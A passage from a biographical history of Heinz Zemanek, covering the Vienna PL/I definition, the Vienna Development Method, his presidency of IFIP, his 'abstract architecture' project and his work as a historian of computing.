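The Vienna laboratory finished the first version of its definition in December 1966, on schedule. It ran to more than 300 pages and had eight authors. The second version, of June 1968, was easier to read, came with a guide to the notation and covered more of the language. It also described storage in a new way, by listing the properties that any correct storage must have instead of constructing one. The third and last version followed in April 1969. That August, the computer scientist J.A.N. Lee, who used the notation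 to define the language BASIC, named the notation the Vienna Definition Language (VDL).

People at IBM called the definition the Vienna telephone directory. Cliff Jones, who came to Vienna from Hursley in 1968, remembers that 500 copies were printed on very thin paper. In *The Transition from VDL to VDM*, he repeats the claim that a stack of them would have been taller than St Stephen's Cathedral, which would require each copy to be about 27 centimetres thick.

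### What it was good for

Jones had helped to test the first PL/I compiler at Hursley. The compiler passed 635 handwritten test cases and many more generated by a program, but then failed on an embarrassing number of customers' programs. He concluded that testing alone could not make a compiler reliable, and hoped that designers could work from a formal definition and prove their design correct.

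The group did manage this for individual parts of a compiler. In 1970 Jones and Lucas proved that a standard technique for finding local variables, devised by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, agreed with the Vienna definition. In a similar study, Jones and Wolfgang Henhapl found several errors in the Hursley compiler. The developers corrected the errors but thought that finding them had not been worth a couple of months of a mathematician's time.

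The work had its clearest practical influence on the American PL/I standard of 1976. Like the Vienna definition, the standard consists mainly of a grammar for the program text, an abstract syntax, a translator between them and an abstract machine. But it describes the machine's steps in stylized English, which is closer to what Hursley had done.

### The objections

IBM's own language developers were among the harshest critics of the PL/I definition. In early 1967 one of them, G. W. Bonsall, reported that his team had not tried to check it in detail because its size and complexity had put them off. He listed ten questions that anyone extending PL/I had to answer, and found that the definition helped with two. Zemanek blamed unrealistic expectations. He told Aspray that management had wanted a machine that takes in a piece of text and puts out its meaning. He also maintained that PL/I was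 as ugly as the definition made it look, although people protested that it could not be.

Walk likewise attributed most of the difficulty to the designers having created the notation of PL/I first, leaving the Vienna group to invent a system that would give it a meaning. This answers much of the complaint about bulk, but Hursley covered nearly the whole language in 155 pages, less than half the length of the Vienna version, although it gave up full formality to do so.

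The definition was also awkward for proofs, though this was due less to PL/I itself. The most tedious step in the proof by Jones and Lucas established only that the environment is the same after a statement as before it. This seemingly obvious fact needed proof because a statement can contain a block or a call that temporarily puts another environment in place. Since the environments were part of the state, which any step might change, Jones and Lucas had to rule out every way the original might fail to return. Jones compares such definitions to Roman numerals, which are adequate for recording numbers but poor for calculating with them. Walk thought the smaller examples had shown that proofs were possible in principle, but that they might become impossibly long for a language as large as PL/I.

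A more fundamental objection is that a program's meaning depends on how the language's definers happened to design the abstract machine. Two machines can give the same answers by different steps, and it is not clear which steps belong to the meaning. Walk listed this among the questions VDL had left open. Lucas had found a way round it in one case, where Vienna and Hursley had modelled local variables differently. He combined the two models into a twin machine that ran both at once, and proved that every step preserved a fixed relation between them. He could then erase whichever half he no longer needed. This showed that the two models were equivalent, but every other pair of models would need its own proof.

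*Algol 60 @ 60* (Astarte, 2020), a set of seminar lecture notes, calls the method "powerful, but awkward to use" and remarks that it gave definitions by abstract machine a bad name. The method put off Gordon Plotkin in Edinburgh, among others. He attended a seminar on the PL/I machine and found its states far too big. In 1981 he presented a much simpler way of defining languages by the steps their programs take, which revived the approach.

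### From VDL to VDM

In late 1972 IBM asked the Vienna laboratory to write a PL/I compiler for a planned new type of computer. The group decided to start from a new formal definition, this time in the denotational style that Strachey had developed with the American logician Dana Scott. Bekič had spent a year in London with Landin, and Scott had lectured in Vienna in 1969, so the group already knew the ideas.

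A denotational definition assigns a mathematical object to each part of a program, rather than describing steps, and builds the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts. Doubling *x* is the function that takes *x* to 2*x*, and adding 3 is the function that takes *x* to *x* + 3. Doubling and then adding 3 takes *x* to 2*x* + 3 on any machine, while adding 3 and then doubling takes it to 2*x* + 6. If *x* is 1, the results are 5 and 8, the two final values of *x* in the earlier example.

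The new definition also took the environment out of the state and made it a separate input. A reader could then see at once that a statement could not change the environment, and the tedious step in the earlier proof was no longer needed. To handle jumps, each statement produced not only a new state but also, if a jump was under way, a note of its destination. The program then skipped the following statements until it reached the place that dealt with the note. Jones concedes that people could still read nearly all of the definition as a series of steps. For him, the style's main advantage was that it forced its writers to think about what mattered.

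The definition appeared in December 1974, with almost 100 pages of formulas and about as many of commentary. It covered only a subset of PL/I, leaving out the parallel tasks that had made the earlier version so complicated. In 1975 IBM cancelled the computer, and over the following months the leading people began to leave. Jones and his Danish colleague Dines Bjørner preserved the work in a book, published in 1978, under the name Vienna Development Method (VDM).

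Most later users applied VDM to ordinary programs instead of programming languages. They began with an abstract specification and turned it into a program in small steps, proving each step correct. For example, a specification might describe a set of customers, while the program stores a list. The developer defines a function that recovers the set from the list, and proves that adding a customer to the list has the same effect as adding one to the set. But Bjørner's group in Denmark still applied VDM to a language, using a VDM definition to produce a compiler for Ada in much less time than usual.

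### Who did what

Jones, Walk, Neuhold and another former member, Hermann Maurer, all told Astarte that Lucas and Bekič were the real geniuses behind the language work. The first version of the definition credits the approach and basic notions largely to Lucas and Walk. Both accounts can be true, because Bekič often left his writings unfinished or unpublished. He died in a mountain accident in 1982, before he could write a retrospective, as Lucas and Walk did.

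Zemanek's own technical contribution was small. He published a paper in 1966 on what the philosophical study of signs could offer programming languages, and co-wrote a report on the text system that checked the definition for typing errors. Maurer said that Zemanek was not much of a researcher. Walk told Astarte that in his obituary of Zemanek he had carefully avoided calling him a strong scientist, and instead called him a master of communication.

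They did not mean this as a dismissal. Zemanek had found most of these people as students, got them a place at IBM, argued for the definition before anyone had asked for it, and brought the leading experts to Baden. He then protected the group while it spent about five years on a document that many of its intended readers did not want. He encouraged his staff to take doctorates and used his contacts to find them good posts when they left. Neuhold compared the laboratory under him to an instantaneous water heater, which people entered cold and left hot. Zemanek therefore made the formal definition of PL/I possible, but he did not devise it.

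In the 1970s Zemanek gave more and more of his time to IFIP. The best date for Kurt Walk formally succeeding him as director is 1976. Walk dates his own time as manager from 1976 to 1992, and Astarte gives 1976 as the year Zemanek left to become an IBM Fellow. Jones (2018), in *My links and thanks to the IBM Vienna Lab*, says Walk took over before the new computer was cancelled in 1975, and in another passage Astarte also has Walk in charge during the compiler project. Walk may well have been running the laboratory from day to day by then. When he took over, the laboratory had lost most of its theorists and was turning to commercial software.

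## What did Zemanek do for IFIP, as an IBM Fellow and as a historian?

Zemanek's work for IFIP began two years before he joined IBM and continued long after he gave up the laboratory. The idea for the federation came from Isaac Auerbach, an American computer engineer. At a conference in Boston in November 1955, Auerbach noticed that his colleagues talked as if almost nothing was happening in computing outside the United States, and he proposed an international meeting. UNESCO took up the proposal and held the meeting in Paris from 15 to 20 June 1959, with about 1,800 people attending.

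During that week the organizers also agreed to create a permanent body. In a memoir reprinted in IFIP's *Obituaries*, Auerbach explained that it was to be a society of societies, without individual members, so that it would not compete with the national societies. Thirteen national societies had accepted the statutes by 1 January 1960, and IFIP legally came into existence.

Zemanek attended the Paris conference and represented Austria in IFIP from then on. He already liked such meetings. The 1955 Darmstadt conference, where he announced the Mailüfterl, had included speakers from both German states, the United States and the Soviet Union. He later praised Auerbach for creating, in the middle of the Cold War, a means of cooperation that included the enemy. He believed that people who understood information technology knew how much depended on global cooperation and therefore worked for peace.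 This was rather optimistic, given that the US Army had sponsored some of the work on the Mailüfterl.

### A neutral chairman

IFIP set up TC-2, its committee on programming languages, in about 1962. Through its working group WG 2.1, the committee became responsible for ALGOL, whose designers had strong opinions and often disagreed. Zemanek's group had written an ALGOL 60 compiler, so he knew the language's problems, but he was not one of its thirteen authors and had no design of his own to defend. This made him acceptable as chairman to people who might not have accepted one another.

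The disagreements continued as WG 2.1 designed a successor, ALGOL 68, with the Dutch mathematician Adriaan van Wijngaarden as its main architect. In December 1968 several members, including Edsger Dijkstra and the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, signed a minority report that called the language a failure. A chairman could not settle that dispute, but TC-2 could give people with other interests their own group. WG 2.2, on the formal description of programming concepts, grew out of the Baden conference, and many of the dissenters joined WG 2.3, on programming methodology.

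The archive of Andrei Ershov, one of the Soviet Union's first programming theorists, has a copy of Zemanek's *Report of TC 2 to IFIP Council* (1966), an appendix to the minutes of the committee's seventh meeting. Ershov joined TC-2 soon after its founding and stayed until he died in 1988. In a short tribute, Zemanek told anyone who wanted to meet Ershov to read one of his papers on compilers, including the printed discussion, because the discussion showed how he reacted to questions.

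### President of IFIP

Zemanek was president of IFIP from 1971 to 1974. The IEEE Computer Society's longer biography of him gives these years, but its award profile gives 1968 to 1971, which was the term of his predecessor, the Soviet mathematician Anatol Dorodnicyn. Another account dates his first election by IFIP to 1974, which cannot be right because he was already president at a conference in Vienna that April. IFIP's *Isaac L. Auerbach Award Holders* is unreliable for the dates because it lists him as vice president from 2020 to 2025, although he died in 2014.

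IFIP held its large congresses every three years, and one fell at each end of his term. The first was in Ljubljana, Yugoslavia, from 23 to 28 August 1971. Yugoslavia was communist but did not belong to the Soviet bloc, which made it a convenient meeting place. The invited speakers in dblp's listing of the proceedings, *5. IFIP Congress 1971*, include Ershov and the Americans Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth. The second congress was in Stockholm from 5 to 10 August 1974. According to *At IFIP 74 in Stockholm* (1974), a report in *Communications of the ACM*, it had 88 sessions with 41 invited and 174 contributed papers. King Carl Gustaf of Sweden spoke at the opening. Programme committees chose the papers, so neither congress shows much about Zemanek as president.

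Relations between East and West in IFIP seem to have depended more on habit than on any one initiative. The General Assembly was apolitical by design, and Auerbach claimed that national or political differences had never caused a major rift. The presidency passed from a Russian to an Austrian at IBM without damaging this arrangement, and in 1974 the Bulgarian mathematician Lubomir Iliev became a vice president. It is hard to credit Zemanek with a particular agreement, but his Soviet colleagues clearly respected him. IFIP's newsletter (1994) reported that the Russian Academy of Science elected him a foreign member in March 1994. Nominating him was one of the last things Dorodnicyn did before he died.

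IBM paid for a secretary and an assistant to help Zemanek with IFIP, and let him use the laboratory's resources. He served two organizations whose interests could differ. IFIP's TC-2, for instance, was responsible for ALGOL while IBM was promoting PL/I. Zemanek regarded his research and his work for the profession as interwoven, and did not try to keep the two jobs apart. The Baden conference had shown how well this could work. The drawback for IBM was that its laboratory director was often busy with other work.

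### Human Choice and Computers

When he became president, Zemanek wanted to foster the human side of computing. He tried and failed to organize a conference on people and computers in 1972, and the next year he sought a committee for non-technical questions. The conference, "Human Choice and Computers", finally took place in Vienna from 1 to 5 April 1974. Kreps and Fletcher write in *The impact of Human Choice and Computers and Technical Committee 9* that Zemanek led it as IFIP's president, with support from Fred Margulies, an Austrian who had written on computers and trade unions. They mistakenly call Zemanek the president of IBM Austria instead of the director of the laboratory.

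The organizers deliberately mixed trade unionists, computer specialists and social scientists. After four plenary papers, the participants split into eight groups of about sixteen, each with members from all three professions. The groups held six two-hour meetings and wrote reports for the proceedings.

The discussions were less harmonious than Kreps and Fletcher suggest when they describe the participants as united in their dismay at being reduced to tools of management. The computer specialists were surprised that the others did not consider their inventions neutral. The trade unionists cared about large social questions and showed little interest in improving particular workplaces with computers. The sociologists' theories of how people might use computers sounded to others like a covert attack by management.

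They still agreed to recommend that computer specialists know something about the humanities and management, explain their work to outsiders and look for possible harm before choosing a technology. They also recommended that professional bodies harmonize their codes of practice. Harold Sackman, who had co-edited the proceedings, began a project for an IFIP code of ethics in 1988, but IFIP did not adopt one until 2020.

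The conference ended with a request that IFIP set up a permanent committee. After more lobbying, the General Assembly approved TC-9, a committee on computers and society, in 1976. Its first two working groups dealt with work and with social accountability, and the committee has continued the Vienna conference as a series. Kreps and Fletcher call TC-9 and the conferences the original home of critical academic thinking about information technology. Kreps has chaired TC-9, so this is an insider's judgement, but the committee is the most lasting result of Zemanek's presidency.

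Because IFIP was a federation of national societies, it also gave countries a reason to found one. Auerbach recalled that the Netherlands, Japan and Italy, among others, had no society for information processing when IFIP began, and that people had created them in order to join. Zemanek was responsible for founding the Austrian Computer Society later, in 1975, and was its president until 1976. The IEEE award profile that misdates his IFIP presidency also dates this founding several years too early.

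### Abstract architecture

In 1976 IBM made Zemanek an IBM Fellow, its highest technical rank, which allowed him to choose his own research. He called his project "Abstract Architecture".

The term "architecture" came from IBM's computer designers, among them Fred Brooks and Gerrit Blaauw, who had worked on the System/360. They used it to mean the machine as the programmer sees it, not the circuits inside. Blaauw liked to explain this with a clock. The dial and hands are its architecture, and the works behind the dial are its implementation. A designer can replace a pendulum with an electric motor without changing how people read the clock. Similarly, the System/360 models had the same architecture but different implementations.

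Zemanek wanted to extend this idea to the design of systems in general. The PL/I definition had described a language separately from any compiler, and he now looked for design principles that would apply to any system. He drew on the Roman architect Vitruvius, on the Viennese biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who had proposed a general theory of systems, and on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

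Zemanek mainly argued that a good design has to be more than correct. A formal specification can help programmers show that a product does what its designers specified, but the designers may have specified something clumsy or useless. He therefore thought designers need a philosophy and a set of principles before they start on the details. He also thought that every formal description loses something human, which designers should restore during or after the architectural work, in a phase he called "re-humanization".

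Zemanek gave Davis a simple example in 2005. Someone who switches on a computer sees the name of a company, then numbers and codes that mean nothing to him, and then has to wait while the machine loads its programs. All of this may be working correctly, but the user wanted none of it. Zemanek said that computers had spread to more and more fields without becoming easier to use in any of them.

For similar reasons, he was interested in Wittgenstein, who had trained as an engineer and helped to design a house in Vienna. Zemanek told Davis that the first text his group put into a computer was Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, a book of numbered propositions about language and the world. He hoped to translate it into programmers' vocabulary by replacing words, but no single word occurred often enough for this to make a difference. He then applied the book to Vienna's trams, starting with "The Vienna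 street car system is everything that is the case". The result was nonsense, but he thought it showed Wittgenstein's method.

Abstract architecture did not become a discipline. When Zemanek presented it at a Danish winter school on software specification, he conceded that his principles were not original, and not even a first draft of a science of design. They still needed refinement, comparison with important examples of bad design, and proposals for fixing those designs. Without that work they were closer to good advice than to a theory, because a designer could accept all of them and still not know what to do when two conflicted.

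He was more specific about why software fails so much more often than hardware, although both rest on the same simple logic of true and false. Part of his answer to Davis was that software has to connect the formal world of the machine with a reality that is not logical. He joked that one should define a human being formally before using a computer. But he put more weight on the lack of checking. A manufacturer can test a circuit thoroughly once and then produce it in large numbers, while programmers mostly just write. He blamed the mathematicians who had shaped programming. In mathematics they could rely on colleagues to check their work, but in programming nobody did so outside numerical calculation. He proposed stopping all programming worldwide, returning it to the universities and having one giant institution develop it into proper engineering. The plan was hopeless, and he can hardly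 have meant it literally.

### The historian

In June 1976, a few months into his fellowship or shortly before it, Zemanek spoke on the Central European prehistory of computing at a conference in Los Alamos attended by many of the field's pioneers. Most histories of the computer at the time concentrated on the United States and Britain, and Zemanek wanted to add the inventors of the Habsburg monarchy and its successor states. He brought renewed attention to Otto Schäffler, a forgotten Viennese telegraph manufacturer who supplied punched-card machines for the Austrian census of 1890 and in 1895 patented a switchboard for changing what the machines counted. Another Viennese, Gustav Tauschek, patented a magnetic drum store in the early 1930s, a quarter of a century before Kudielka built one for the Mailüfterl.

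Such cases show that people in Vienna had some of the ideas early, but not that later computer builders learned from them. Histories of forerunners usually have this weakness.

Zemanek argued that Americans tended to attribute a whole field to one person. He told Davis that Japanese engineers had worked out switching algebra, the mathematics of relay circuits, before Shannon did. He had good grounds, since Akira Nakashima published on the subject in the mid-1930s and Shannon wrote his thesis in 1937. Zemanek considered the computer design named after John von Neumann essentially trivial, but said that nobody could overrate what von Neumann had done to make mathematicians take computing seriously.

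His comparison of Shannon with the physicist Dennis Gabor, who published a theory of communication two years earlier, in 1946, is a good example of how he explained success. Both men, he said, had gone to the "warehouse of mathematics" for a pulse from which to build up signals:

- Shannon took the function sin(*x*)/*x*. It has its peak at *x* = 0 and is exactly zero at π, 2π, 3π and so on. If the pulses are π apart, each one peaks where all the others are zero, so a measurement at that point gives the height of one pulse alone.
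- Gabor took the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. It falls very quickly but never reaches zero, so each pulse slightly disturbs the measurement of every other.

Zemanek concluded that Gabor had "grasped the wrong item" and that his theory had broken down as a result. This judgement is too harsh, because engineers still use Gabor's pulses to analyse sounds and images. But it explains why Shannon's choice was so convenient for sampling signals.

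Zemanek was less reliable on the British mathematician Alan Turing. He credited Turing with the wartime codebreaking machine Colossus, which the engineer Tommy Flowers designed. He also accused Turing of proposing, in a 1950 paper on machine intelligence, that scientists could settle definitions by a vote. But in that paper Turing called it absurd to define "think" by an opinion poll.

Zemanek was an editor of the *Annals of the History of Computing*, the field's main journal, and often wrote for it. He also edited *A Quarter Century of IFIP* (1986), for which Auerbach wrote his account of the federation's founding, and arranged a history of computers in words and pictures for the Technical Museum in Vienna. At IFIP's congress in Hamburg in 1994, the sessions on computer history with Zemanek, Konrad Zuse and the British pioneer Maurice Wilkes drew large crowds.

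Zemanek also wrote about a much earlier figure than Schäffler, the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi. The word "algorithm" comes from al-Khwarizmi's name, and "algebra" from the title of one of his books. In 1979 Ershov and Knuth organized a symposium in Soviet Uzbekistan, near the region from which al-Khwarizmi took his name. Zemanek contributed a long study of al-Khwarizmi's background, personality, mathematics and influence.

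He also wrote a book on calendars, *Kalender und Chronologie*. The subject suited him because he had spent years trying to fit exact rules to irregular real-world things. The solar year lasts about 365.2422 days, so a calendar year with a whole number of days can't match it exactly. The Gregorian calendar adds 97 leap days every 400 years, which gives an average year of 365.2425 days and an error of about one day in three thousand years.

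Zemanek then wrote several books for a wider public, including *Weltmacht Computer* ("Computer as World Power", 1991), *Das geistige Umfeld der Informationstechnik* ("The Intellectual Environment of Information Technology", 1992) and *Vom Mailüfterl zum Internet* ("From the Mailüfterl to the Internet", 2001). He liked to compare a software project to Pieter Bruegel's *Tower of Babel*, which hangs in Vienna. In the painting, masons work on the upper storeys while parts of the lower ones are still unfinished. The tower leans, people have already moved in, and the king has come to inspect the site.

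Zemanek was better at criticizing the present than at predicting the future. In 2005 he expected electronics to reach its physical limit in about 2015 and optical computers, perhaps a million times faster, to take over. They have not replaced electronic ones. He admitted to Davis that as a young man he had not foreseen how far computers would spread, though he had never thought they were only for mathematics.

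In the same interview, he said of artificial intelligence that "it is either intelligent or artificial, never both". He accepted that programs could solve problems for which people need intelligence, but he gave the credit to the programmers. He also thought that thinking involved more than solving problems and that machines had no mind. His most specific claim was that nobody could write a program that develops another program from the "illogic situation" in which people start. He was wrong about this, since AI models now write working software from requests in informal language. He could still have insisted that they have no mind, but that claim is difficult to test because he refused to define the word.

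### Honours and last years

In 1972, Austria's trade association gave Zemanek its Wilhelm Exner Medal for research that benefits industry. The Austrian Academy of Sciences elected him a corresponding member in 1979 and a full member in 1984, and he also belonged to the Spanish, Bavarian and Russian academies. The IEEE Computer Society named him a Computer Pioneer in 1986. In 1998 he received the Auerbach Award, IFIP's highest distinction.

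Since 1985 the Austrian Computer Society has given a Heinz Zemanek Prize to young computer scientists. TU Wien named a lecture hall after him, and he kept teaching at the university long after he left the laboratory. He died in Vienna on 16 July 2014, at the age of 94.
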